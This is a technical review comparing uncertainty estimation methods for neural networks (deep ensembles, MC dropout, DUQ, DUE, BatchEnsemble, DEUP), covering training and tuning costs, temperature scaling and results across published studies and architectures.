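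By these figures, training DUQ takes 4.9 times as long as training one network. In the DUE paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues give 3.5 times. They used the same model of graphics card but a Wide ResNet, so the backbone may explain the difference. Compared with training an ensemble of five, DUQ saves 30% of the time at the lower ratio but almost none at the higher one. DUE took 107 seconds per epoch, against 103 for a plain Wide ResNet, which makes it nearly 4% slower, although the paper's text gives 3%.

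MC dropout trains only one network, but that network may need longer to converge. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) trained Wide ResNets for 400 epochs with dropout and 300 without. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2019) used 60,000 training steps with dropout and 40,000 without on one of its tasks.

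The methods also need different amounts of memory. For ten classes, DUQ's class matrices add 2.6 million weights to the roughly 11.2 million in a ResNet-18. DUE's ten inducing points, each with 640 features, add 6,400 numbers, or 64,000 if each class has its own points. Either number is very small compared with the number of weights in a Wide ResNet.

The table gives each computing cost as a multiple of that of one ordinary network. The last column lists the settings specific to each method that require a new training run for every value tried.

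| Method | Training | Prediction | Stored weights | Settings that need retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 | None of its own |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 1 to 1.5 | 10, or little more than 1 with dropout only before the last layer | 1 | Dropout rate, position of the dropout layers |
| DUQ | 4.9 or 3.5 | 1.25 | About 1.2 with ten classes | Length scale, penalty weight |
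| DUE | 1.04 | About 1 | About 1 | Lipschitz bound, number of inducing points |

These figures measure computation, not waiting time, which is shorter if an ensemble's members train in parallel.

### What a search costs

Tuning multiplies the compute needed for training. If an experimenter tries 20 settings for each method, a deep ensemble tuned on single networks takes as much compute as 24 training runs of one ordinary network. This is one fewer than the 25 calculated earlier because here the best trial network becomes the ensemble's first member. DUQ takes as much compute as 98 runs, since each of its 20 trials is equivalent to 4.9 runs.

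| Method | Cost of trying 20 settings and training the final model |
|---|---|
| MC dropout | 20 to 30 |
| DUE | 21 |
| Deep ensemble of five, settings tried on single networks | 24 |
| DUQ, at 3.5 runs per trial | 70 |
| DUQ, at 4.9 runs per trial | 98 |
| Deep ensemble of five, settings tried on whole ensembles | 100 |

This illustrative calculation is based on the assumptions that every trial runs for the full number of epochs, the experimenter keeps the winning network instead of retraining it, and every DUQ trial includes the gradient penalty. In the original DUQ experiments, the length scale was chosen with the penalty off, which takes less computing. Ten trials without the penalty and ten with it would take about as much computing as 62 runs. The figure of 24 also depends on the assumption that settings copied from a single network suit the ensemble, which is only roughly true.

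Comparing the methods at an equal number of trials therefore differs from comparing them at an equal amount of computation. With the 24 runs that the ensemble needs, an experimenter could try only four settings for DUQ. With the 98 runs that DUQ needs, the experimenter could try 94 for the ensemble.

Training and tuning are done only once, though, while prediction takes computation for every input. As a rough illustration, if training on one image takes three times the computation of predicting it, a run of 75 epochs on 50,000 images takes as much computation as about 11 million single-network predictions, and DUQ's 74 extra runs take as much as about 830 million. For each image, DUQ saves the computation of 3.75 single-network predictions compared with an ensemble of five, so it would make up for the extra runs after about 220 million images. A large online service might process that many,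 but a hospital probably would not.

### The same number of members and passes

One way to equalise the computation used for prediction is to compare an ensemble of $M$ networks with $M$ dropout passes, and to repeat this for several values of $M$. Gustafsson and colleagues did this because earlier comparisons had used a single value, such as eight. They trained networks only on computer-generated driving scenes and tested them on real ones. For depth completion, in which a network estimates the distance to every pixel from a photo and a few laser measurements, they tried ensembles of up to 32 networks. For a second task, labelling each pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on, they tried up to 16. They repeated each measurement with different networks to see how much the results varied.

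To score the uncertainty estimates, they removed pixels from most to least uncertain and plotted the error on the remaining pixels. They did the same with the pixels sorted by their actual error, which is the best possible order. The score is the area between the two curves, which is zero for a perfect ranking.

On depth completion, the ensemble ranked pixels better than MC dropout, and both methods improved at a similar rate as $M$ grew. The ensemble's calibration improved with more members, while MC dropout's got steadily worse with more passes. This may be because a small number of passes underestimates the variance. If the dropout rate makes the predictions spread too widely, the underestimate partly offsets this, and extra passes remove the offset and make the prediction intervals too wide. On street scenes, both methods improved with $M$ on every score, and the ensemble generally improved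 faster.

Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that ensembling should be the new go-to method. Their comparison supports this for users limited by prediction time, but the methods received very different amounts of training. The sixteen street-scene networks took 640,000 training steps in total, compared with 60,000 for the dropout network. For both driving tasks, they used a dropout rate of 0.5, with dropout layers placed in positions inspired by earlier papers. They acknowledge that careful tuning could close the gap on individual tasks.

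A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that changing the length of training can reverse the ranking of methods. Gustafsson and colleagues fitted a noisy sine curve and measured how closely each method matched the predictions of a computationally demanding Bayesian reference method. Two of the methods, SGLD and SGHMC, collect many sets of weights from one long training run with deliberately added noise. Both beat ensembles trained with ordinary gradient descent when this run was 256 times as long as the training of one ensemble member, but the ensembles did better when it was 64 times as long.

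### Temperature scaling before the comparison

Giving each method the same amount of computation isn't enough for a fair comparison by NLL, because a method can score badly just by being too confident overall. Temperature scaling corrects this with almost no extra computation. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, the temperature, which the experimenter chooses to minimize NLL on held-out data.

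Suppose a two-class model is right 90% of the time but always reports 98.2% confidence, which gives an NLL of 0.418. A second model is right 88% of the time and always reports 88% confidence. Its NLL is 0.367, so it looks better than the first. But scaling the first model's outputs with a temperature of 1.82 lowers its confidence to 90% and its NLL to 0.325, which makes the first model look better.

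Ashukha and colleagues found such reversals in real experiments and argue that researchers should compare likelihoods only at each method's best temperature. Standard datasets such as CIFAR-10 have no separate validation set, so the team split the test set in half, chose the temperature on one half, scored the other, and averaged the results over five random splits. MC dropout often had a better likelihood on CIFAR-10 than a single network before temperature scaling, but the difference nearly disappeared for most architectures afterwards. Much of dropout's apparent benefit therefore came from making the probabilities less extreme, which temperature scaling can do with a single constant.

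Ensembles need temperature scaling too. Ashukha and colleagues gave each member of an ImageNet ensemble a different random crop of the image, a technique called test-time augmentation. Accuracy rose, but the likelihood without temperature scaling got worse. At the best temperature, augmentation improved the NLL from 0.805 to 0.793 for ten networks and from 0.788 to 0.739 for fifty.

Test-time augmentation is also a strong baseline on its own. One network that averaged its predictions over 50 random crops had an NLL of 0.805, the same as an ensemble of ten networks without augmentation. It took five times the computation at prediction time but a tenth of the training.

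### How many independent networks a method is worth

The same paper introduces the deep ensemble equivalent, which expresses a method's performance as the size of the deep ensemble that would match it. For a method that averages $k$ predictions,

$$\mathrm{DEE}(k) = \min\{\,l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{method}}(k)\,\},$$

where CLL is the average log-likelihood at the best temperature. Scores between whole numbers of networks come from linear interpolation. If one network has an NLL of 0.30 and two have 0.26, a method with 0.28 is worth 1.5 networks.

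The table compares MC dropout with snapshot ensembles, which save a copy of the weights each time the learning rate falls to nearly zero during one long training run.

| Dataset and network | MC dropout, 10 passes | MC dropout, 100 passes | Snapshot ensemble, 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
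| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 |

MC dropout with a hundred passes performed at most as well as an ensemble of 1.5 networks. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, it was equivalent to 1.1 networks, but so was a single network without dropout at prediction time, so the passes added nothing there. MC dropout does much worse than even a small ensemble when both use the same computation for prediction, but it does much better when the comparison equalizes training computation instead. The Wide ResNet with dropout took a third more epochs to train than an ordinary one and performed as well as an ensemble of 1.4 or 1.5 networks.

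The ranking of snapshot ensembles also depends on whether computation matters more in training or in prediction. On CIFAR-10, ten copies perform as well as an ensemble of 2.5 ordinary Wide ResNets. The ten copies take 400 epochs to train, at 40 each, while the 2.5 ordinary networks would take 750, at 300 each. The snapshot ensemble therefore needs roughly half the training but four times as many predictions. Across their CIFAR experiments, Ashukha and colleagues found that methods of this kind needed two to five times fewer training epochs than deep ensembles but up to 25 times more computation at prediction time for the same performance.

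The deep ensemble equivalent is a limited measure of epistemic uncertainty because it uses only familiar test data. On such data, the scaled log-likelihood correlates with accuracy at more than 0.95, so a method's score mostly reflects how well it classifies. A method could score only 1.1 networks and still detect unfamiliar images well.

The comparison also depends on how well the experimenter trained the reference networks. On CIFAR-10, a snapshot ensemble of about 70 Wide ResNet copies matched 100 independent networks, and Ashukha and colleagues think this may mean the independent networks needed longer training. They reused published settings for most methods and suspect that the best settings vary with the computing budget. MC dropout's low scores partly reflect the chosen dropout rates, which were 0.5 for VGG16 and 0.3 for the Wide ResNet.

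### One larger network instead of several

Both comparisons assume that all the networks are the same size, but an experimenter could also use an ensemble's computation to run one larger network. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, giving about as many as an ensemble of four. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ensembles have advantages that a larger network lacks.

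On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single WideResNet-18-4 had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18, and for largely the same images. This was also true on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same ten classes.

Abe and colleagues then examined whether disagreement between members gives an ensemble extra information about unfamiliar data. For class probabilities $p$, they measured uncertainty as $U = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, which for an ensemble splits exactly into two parts:

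$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{average of the members}} + \underbrace{\sum_c \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,c})}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

If two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each has an uncertainty of 0.18, the disagreement is 0.32 and the total is 0.5.

Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted data than on familiar data. But when Abe and colleagues compared images for which the members' average uncertainty was the same, disagreement was nearly the same for both kinds of data. This held for ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement rose on shifted data because the individual networks became less certain, so it added little information beyond the networks' own uncertainty. The relationship between performance on familiar data and performance on shifted data was also the same for ensembles as for single networks.

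This is good evidence that an ensemble's accuracy under mild shifts doesn't come from something only ensembles can do. The shifted datasets contained the same classes as the training data, either in newly collected photos or with added blur and noise, so the evidence is weaker for detecting unfamiliar classes, such as street numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. A single large network also provides no mutual information. Abe and colleagues matched models by performance rather than by the amount of computing they needed, so their comparison doesn't establish which option needs less.

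### BatchEnsemble as a cheap substitute

BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, tries to keep the separate members while sharing most of their weights. Each layer has one shared weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ has two short vectors $r_i$ and $s_i$ that rescale its rows and columns:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights. BatchEnsemble needs 266,240, only 1.6% more than one network.

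Two studies from January 2026 reach different conclusions about it. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs and used four members or four dropout passes. In the table, disagreement is the average mutual information on SVHN images.

| Method | NLL on CIFAR-10 | AUROC against SVHN | Disagreement on SVHN | Weights (millions) | Training time (minutes) |
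|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.237 | 0.893 ± 0.024 | None | 11.17 | 15 |
| MC dropout | 0.210 | 0.884 ± 0.009 | 0.122 | 11.17 | 18 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.230 | 0.888 ± 0.020 | 0.010 | 11.22 | 61 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.152 | 0.924 ± 0.011 | 0.277 | 44.71 | 75 |

BatchEnsemble performed barely better than a single network, and its members' predictions almost always agreed. In a small network trained on MNIST, the members' weights were also nearly identical. Zamyatin and colleagues conclude that BatchEnsemble behaves more like a single model than a true ensemble.

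It also saved little training time. Zamyatin and colleagues repeated every training image four times so that each member saw all the data, and training took about four times as long as it did for one network. Splitting each batch between the members avoids the extra time, but each member then sees only a quarter of the data per epoch.

A deep ensemble of three networks would be a useful control. It would take about 56 minutes, three quarters of the four-network ensemble's 75 and less than BatchEnsemble took. If the gain in NLL follows the $1-1/M$ pattern, three networks would reach about 0.16, far better than BatchEnsemble's 0.230. On this evidence, BatchEnsemble is worth considering only when memory is the main constraint.

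The MC dropout row needs some caution because Zamyatin and colleagues describe switching dropout on only at prediction time, which differs from the original method. They also didn't apply temperature scaling, so MC dropout's lower NLL than the single network's may only reflect better calibration, especially since its accuracy was slightly lower (93.6% against 94.1%).

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) tested BatchEnsemble on tabular data and time series instead of images. They concluded that it matches deep ensembles and clearly beats MC dropout. Their clearest example is a regression task on California housing data, where they moved the examples with extreme values of two important features from the training set to the test set. On the shifted data, BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble both had an RMSE of about 0.18,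 while MC dropout and the single network had about 0.54.

The two studies' results are more similar on how much members disagree. In both, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed much less than separate networks on unfamiliar data, by a factor of five on housing and 28 on SVHN. On the shifted housing data, the epistemic variance was 0.386 for the deep ensemble, 0.176 for MC dropout and 0.073 for BatchEnsemble. The studies' conclusions differ partly because Zamyatin and colleagues treat low disagreement as a failure, while Blørstad and colleagues give more weight to prediction error, NLL and calibration.

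Low disagreement isn't necessarily a fault in regression. An RMSE of 0.18 corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.03. On the shifted housing data, the deep ensemble's average total variance was 0.417, about 13 times its mean squared error, while BatchEnsemble's was 0.111, or 3.4 times. By this rough check, both methods overestimated uncertainty on average, but BatchEnsemble did so by less.

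The tasks also left different amounts of room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble lowered the NLL by about a third compared with one network. On a second regression dataset, about diabetes, all the methods had similar prediction errors, so matching the deep ensemble was easy. Network size and training length may also matter. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their results and Wen and colleagues' stronger ones to scale, because the original experiments used wider, deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs. Neither study varied network size to test this. Blørstad and colleagues also used one fixed set of hyperparameters, so an unsuitable dropout rate could explain some of MC dropout's poor result on the shifted housing data.

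## Two studies that ran the methods on a shared network

Even when methods use equal computation, a difference in backbone can change AUROC by more than the choice of method does. Two studies therefore trained competing methods on the same network. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2021) compared single-pass methods such as DUQ with MC dropout and deep ensembles. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain et al., 2021) used deep ensembles, MC dropout, DUQ and DUE as baselines for a new method.

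### Ranking predictions on altered images

Postels and colleagues trained each method five times on a shared backbone. They chose the strength of each method's regularisation, such as DUQ's penalty weight, using validation loss. One test used CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test photos altered in 15 ways, including blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. Another used simulated street scenes.

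Their main score measures how well uncertainty separates right predictions from wrong ones. To compute it, they sort the predictions from least to most uncertain, find the accuracy of the most certain 10%, 20% and so on, divide each accuracy by the overall accuracy, average the results and subtract 1. They then divide by the score of a perfect ordering to get the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), which is 1 for a perfect ordering, about 0 for a random one and negative for one that is worse than random.

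Suppose a model makes four predictions and gets one wrong, for an overall accuracy of 0.75. If the wrong prediction is the most uncertain, the accuracies are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, and the score before the last division is 0.25. If the wrong prediction is the second most uncertain, the accuracies are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, and the score is 0.14. The rAULC is then 0.14/0.25, or about 0.56.

Postels and colleagues call this property calibration, but rAULC depends only on the order of the predictions. A model whose confidence is 99% where it should be 70% can still get a perfect score, so rAULC is closer to a measure of selective prediction than to calibration error.

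On CIFAR-10-C, MC dropout scored 0.866, the deep ensemble 0.850, the entropy of an ordinary softmax network 0.782 and DUQ 0.773. The two methods that average several predictions did clearly better than DUQ, which did no better than the ordinary network. DUQ also failed to train on CIFAR-100 and on street-scene segmentation, where every pixel is labelled. Kotelevskii and colleagues had similar trouble with DUQ when there were many classes.

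Postels and colleagues suggest that single-pass methods do worse because they treat the trained weights as certain. Such methods can detect that an input is unusual, but not that other weights would fit the training data equally well and give a different answer. This is plausible, but it explains a low rAULC only if ignoring uncertainty about the weights lowers the estimates by a larger proportion for wrong predictions than for correct ones. If it lowered every estimate by the same proportion, the order of the predictions wouldn't change.

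### A selection rule that switched off DUQ's penalty

In a separate test on rotated MNIST digits, the correlation between DUQ's penalty weight and the quality of its uncertainty estimates was −0.83, so a stronger penalty was associated with worse estimates. The first version of the paper also found no sign that stronger distance preservation improved OOD detection for DUQ or for methods that use spectral normalisation. Postels and colleagues suspect that the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of how different the images are.

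The −0.83 comes from a small network with three hidden layers of 100 units, so it is weak evidence about photos. Rotated digits are also an odd test of sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs, because an upside-down 6 looks like a familiar 9. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the penalty clearly raised DUQ's AUROC.

The rule for selecting the penalty weight may matter more than the correlation. For MNIST, Postels and colleagues searched 16 weights between 0 and 0.5, and 0 gave the lowest validation loss. They also used a weight of 0 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A weight of 0 removes the part of DUQ that is meant to prevent feature collapse.

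The same rule gave DUE a Lipschitz bound of 9 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on SVHN, compared with 3 in the original DUE experiments. A bound of 9 hardly constrains the network. Validation loss measures the fit to familiar data, and both constraints restrict that fit, so the rule predictably weakened them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had rejected accuracy as a criterion for choosing the penalty weight for much the same reason.

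The appendix lists these settings for a ResNet-18, but the main CIFAR results use a ResNet-50, so the DUQ that scored 0.773 may still have used the penalty. With the ResNet-50, DUQ reportedly took 3.2 times as long to train as a softmax network, whereas DUQ without its penalty took only 1.3 times as long in its inventors' tests. The timed run therefore probably computed the penalty, but we can't tell from the timing what weight it had.

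### DUE in the first version of the paper

The appendix also lists settings for DUE, although the main text of the 2022 version leaves DUE out of the evaluation. The settings seem to belong to the first version (2021), in which Postels and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and reported results for all four methods. In that version's CIFAR-10 test of rAULC, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the test images.

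| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Noisy CIFAR-10, rAULC | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC | FashionMNIST against MNIST, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 84.5% | 0.434 ± 0.174 | 0.831 ± 0.010 | 0.732 ± 0.035 |
| MC dropout | 86.0% | 0.655 ± 0.008 | 0.852 ± 0.009 | 0.958 ± 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.9% | 0.606 ± 0.032 | 0.798 ± 0.029 | 0.870 ± 0.015 |
| DUQ | 77.2% | 0.372 ± 0.132 | 0.768 ± 0.050 | 0.951 ± 0.011 |
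| DUE | 84.6% | 0.596 ± 0.032 | 0.843 ± 0.047 | 0.682 ± 0.019 |

DUE ranked its predictions on noisy photos about as well as the ensemble did. Its low score on FashionMNIST is probably due to the shared network, which for this column is the small one with three hidden layers and no residual connections. The argument that DUE prevents feature collapse depends on residual connections, and Postels and colleagues themselves note that spectral normalisation requires them.

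The low accuracies are a bigger problem. Van Amersfoort and colleagues reached 94.1% with a softmax ResNet-18 in 75 epochs, while the softmax network here reached only 84.5% in 400. One known difference is that van Amersfoort and colleagues randomly cropped their training images, whereas Postels and colleagues list only flips and changes of brightness and contrast. The networks here make two or three times as many errors as they need to, so their uncertainty rankings may not hold for well-trained networks.

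The ensemble's OOD results also changed a great deal between versions. Its AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.798 in 2021 to 0.937 in 2022. Against STL-10, a photo dataset that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.982 to 0.875. MC dropout's AUROC against STL-10 barely changed, from 0.687 to 0.686, so the 2021 ensemble figures are doubtful.

In the 2022 results, whether the ensemble or MC dropout scored higher depended on the unfamiliar dataset. The ensemble scored higher on SVHN (0.937 to 0.885) but lower on CIFAR-100 (0.758 to 0.820). DUQ scored 0.843 on SVHN and 0.766 on CIFAR-100.

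### Different optimisers on the same backbone

The ResNet-18 models differ in their training settings as well as their uncertainty method. Postels and colleagues trained the dropout network and the ten ensemble members with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.003. The dropout rate was 0.3. They trained DUQ and DUE with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights, at a learning rate of 0.01 and a dropout rate of 0.1. They also lowered the learning rates at different epochs.

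There is a good case for letting the optimiser differ between methods, because someone choosing a method wants to know how well each works when trained properly. DUQ was developed with SGD, and its moving-average centres may not keep up with features that change quickly. If every method had to use Adam, DUQ could do badly just because Adam doesn't suit it.

When methods are trained with different recipes, the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the training. This matters most for DUQ and the softmax network, since they differ in both output layer and optimiser. Different recipes are fair if each comes from an equally thorough search, but Postels and colleagues describe a search only for the regularisation strengths.

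The different training recipe seems to have hurt DUQ. Without the penalty, DUQ was as accurate as a softmax network in van Amersfoort and colleagues' experiments, but 7.3 percentage points less accurate in this study. A softmax network trained with DUQ's SGD recipe would show how much of that gap comes from the recipe. Without this control, the result is better evidence that DUQ is hard to train than that its distances are uninformative.

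### Street scenes at dusk

For the street scenes, Postels and colleagues trained on midday images from a driving simulator, then tested on scenes with the sun progressively lower, down to just below the horizon. They averaged the uncertainty over each image's pixels and checked whether images with higher average uncertainty had more mislabelled pixels.

In the 2021 version, MC dropout had an rAULC of 0.912, against 0.259 for softmax entropy. Among single-pass methods, SNGP scored 0.667, and MIR, which trains a network to reconstruct its input from its features, scored 0.725. All four methods labelled midday scenes about equally well, so the gap in rAULC isn't simply due to better predictions.

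Three of the researchers also helped to develop MIR. Their conclusion that MC dropout beats the single-pass methods under realistic changes goes against that interest, which makes it more credible. But the experiment provides little evidence about the other three methods. It left out deep ensembles because of the memory they require, and it didn't include DUQ or DUE. In the timing test, MC dropout used ten passes and took 14 times as long per prediction as a softmax network, so its advantage may disappear at equal prediction time.

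### Training a second network to predict errors

Lahlou and colleagues start from the objection that disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal mistakes that all its networks share, for example because of their architecture. Jain and Bates exclude this case in their theorem by assuming that the model family contains the true probabilities.

Their method, DEUP (Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction), trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. The estimate is

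$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the predicted loss on input $x$ and $a(x)$ is an estimate of the aleatoric part. The target is the excess risk, which is the same quantity as the regret described earlier. In the image experiments they had no estimate of the aleatoric part and set $a(x)$ to zero.

The second model needs examples of large errors to learn from. Lahlou and colleagues created them by training on eight of CIFAR-10's classes and treating the other two as unfamiliar. They did this for five such splits. The second model's inputs are DUE's variance, an estimate of how common similar images are in the training data, and a marker for whether the image was in the training set, but not the image itself.

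They ran all four standard methods on a ResNet-18, and all except DUE on a ResNet-50. They trained every main network with SGD, using 75 epochs for the ResNet-18 and 125 for the ResNet-50.

| Method | Settings on ResNet-18 | Settings on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5 members, learning rate 0.05 | 5 members, learning rate 0.01 |
| MC dropout | Rate 0.15, 50 passes, learning rate 0.05 | Rate 0.1, 50 passes, learning rate 0.01 |
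| DUQ | Length scale 0.1, penalty weight 0.5, learning rate 0.05 | Length scale 0.2, penalty weight 0.65, learning rate 0.025 |
| DUE | 50 inducing points, Lipschitz bound 2, learning rate 0.05 | Not run |

They set aside 10% of the training images for tuning but don't report how many settings they tried or which score they used to choose among them. They used DUQ's original settings for the ResNet-18.

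### Correlation with the actual error

The main score is the rank correlation between each method's uncertainty and the loss on SVHN images, over three random seeds. It is 1 if ranking the images by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by loss, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Method | Correlation with error, ResNet-18 | Correlation with error, ResNet-50 | AUROC against SVHN, ResNet-18 |
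|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.287 ± 0.002 | 0.312 ± 0.003 | 0.894 ± 0.008 |
| DUQ | 0.376 ± 0.003 | 0.399 ± 0.003 | 0.927 ± 0.013 |
| DUE | 0.378 ± 0.004 | Not run | 0.929 ± 0.005 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 ± 0.004 | 0.401 ± 0.004 | 0.933 ± 0.008 |
| DEUP | 0.426 ± 0.009 | 0.465 ± 0.002 | 0.933 ± 0.010 |

DUQ, DUE and the ensemble perform almost equally, and MC dropout does much worse. DEUP has the highest correlation, but its AUROC only equals the ensemble's.

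The AUROCs and spreads for DUQ and the ensemble are identical to those that van Amersfoort and colleagues published in 2020. New training runs would be unlikely to reproduce four numbers to three decimal places, so these results were probably copied. If so, they don't independently confirm the earlier results. The correlations must be new, because the 2020 paper doesn't report any.

It is also unclear what the correlations measure. An SVHN image belongs to none of the ten classes, so Lahlou and colleagues set its correct output to zero for every class. The loss is therefore high whenever the network is confident in any class. Suppose DUQ's largest kernel value is 0.9 for one SVHN image and 0.5 for another, with all other values near zero. The first image has lower uncertainty but a higher loss (2.30 versus 0.69). On SVHN alone, DUQ's uncertainty and its loss should therefore have a strongly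 negative correlation, not 0.376.

One explanation is that the calculation also included familiar CIFAR-10 images, most of which have both low uncertainty and low loss. If so, the correlation partly measures the same thing as the OOD detection test. The four standard methods do rank in the same order on both scores.

DEUP's lead should also be discounted somewhat, because its inventors chose the comparison and because DEUP uses the variance from DUE, one of the methods it was compared with, as an input. DUE's variance alone had a correlation of 0.378, and DEUP's second model raised it to 0.426 by adding other inputs. This is good evidence that DEUP adds something to DUE. It doesn't show that DEUP beats an ensemble given the same help, since nobody trained a second model on the ensemble's disagreement. Unlike the other methods, DEUP was also trained on artificial unfamiliar classes.

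Lahlou and colleagues say that training DEUP takes about as much compute as training an ensemble of five, but a rough count gives a higher figure. The main network is trained on five splits, each with 80% of the data, and then once on all of it, which amounts to five full training runs. DUE needs another five, and the density estimates add to that.

### Errors in predicting drug combinations

DUE, MC dropout and the ensemble were also tested on a regression task, predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. All the methods use the same kind of network, and the 1,385 drug pairs are divided into training, validation and test sets.

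| Method | Correlation with error | Share of results inside the 68% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 11% |
| DUE | 0.12 ± 0.12 | 15% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.30 ± 0.09 | 11% |
| DEUP | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 36% |

All four methods are overconfident, since fewer than the expected 68% of results fall inside their intervals. DEUP's intervals are much better, but the comparison is unequal because the methods estimate different quantities. Lahlou and colleagues trained the ensemble and the dropout network on squared error, so the spread of their predictions leaves out the noise in the data. DEUP here predicts the total error, including noise, and the test compares every estimate with that total.

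The baselines also used only three ensemble members and three dropout passes, though more passes would have taken almost no effort. With three passes, the relative standard error of a variance estimate is about 100%, and much of the test's ranking is therefore sampling noise.

Lahlou and colleagues tuned DUE more thoroughly, searching over its number of features, inducing points, learning rate and kernel. They used the combination with the highest correlation between uncertainty and error, but DUE still gave nearly the same uncertainty to every drug pair.

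### Different rankings from the same kind of network

Both studies trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it against SVHN, so their results show how much scores can still differ when the backbone is the same. The first column of scores comes from the 2021 version of Postels and colleagues' paper.

| Method | AUROC, Postels and colleagues | AUROC, Lahlou and colleagues | Main differences in settings |
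|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.852 | 0.894 | Dropout rate 0.3 or 0.15 |
| DUE | 0.843 | 0.929 | Lipschitz bound 9 or 2 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.798 | 0.933 | Ten members or five |
| DUQ | 0.768 | 0.927 | Penalty weight 0 or 0.5 |

MC dropout ranks first in one study and last in the other. DUQ's score differs by 0.159 between the studies, which is more than the gap between the best and worst methods within either study (0.084 and 0.039). The ensemble's low score may be an error, but MC dropout's change in rank doesn't depend on that score. DUE ranks above DUQ in both studies.

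If methods share a backbone, one method's lead can't come from having a larger or better network, as it could have when the DUE paper compared a Wide ResNet with a VGG-19. The methods may still differ in the optimiser, the length of training, the number of predictions averaged or the rule for choosing settings. The formula for the uncertainty score can differ too. Postels and colleagues scored ensembles by mutual information, while van Amersfoort and colleagues used the entropy of the averaged prediction.

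A shared network also doesn't suit every method equally. An ensemble can use almost any architecture, whereas DUE needs residual connections and DUQ needs a network whose class centres settle during training. Choosing the network for its accuracy with a softmax output favours the methods that keep that output.

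## Moving to another network architecture

A ranking measured on one network may not hold on another. In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues tested how well three methods distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN with a ResNet-18. They repeated the test with a 28-layer Wide ResNet in the 2021 DUE paper.

| Method | ResNet-18, AUROC | Wide ResNet, AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.906 | 0.932 | +0.026 |
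| Deep ensemble of five | 0.933 | 0.967 | +0.034 |
| DUQ | 0.927 | 0.940 | +0.013 |

The ensemble gained 0.034, more than any gap between methods on the ResNet-18. On the Wide ResNet, only the gap between the ensemble and the single network is larger (0.035). The three methods kept their order, but the ensemble's lead over DUQ grew from 0.006 to 0.027.

The training settings also differed. The ResNet-18 was trained for 75 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.05. The Wide ResNet was trained for 200 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1, dropout, and five times the weight decay. It is therefore impossible to tell from the two papers how much of the gain came from the architecture. The DUE paper also doesn't report DUQ's length scale or penalty weight on the Wide ResNet, so DUQ may have gained less because its settings suited the ResNet-18.

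These shifts make it misleading to copy scores between papers. A single Wide ResNet scores 0.932, about the same as an ensemble of five ResNet-18s at 0.933. Comparing DUE's 0.958 on the Wide ResNet with the ensemble's 0.933 from the DUQ paper would make DUE seem to lead by 0.025, but on the same network it trails the ensemble by 0.009. The DUQ paper contains a real example, for FashionMNIST against MNIST. It lists an ensemble score of 0.861 from its own network and 0.839 from an earlier paper, a difference that van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute to architecture. Their single network scored 0.843, so it would appear to beat an ensemble if compared with the copied figure.

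### Which settings carry over

| Setting | What to do on a new network |
|---|---|
| Ensemble size | Keep |
| Position of the dropout layers | Keep if the new network has the same kind of block, otherwise search |
| Dropout rate | Retune |
| DUE's residual connections | Keep, because the method requires them |
| DUE's Lipschitz bound | Retune |
| DUE's initial length scale and inducing points | Recompute from the new features |
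| DUQ's length scale | Keep or rescale as a starting value, then retune |
| DUQ's penalty weight | Retune |
| Decay of DUQ's class centres | Rescale with the batch size |
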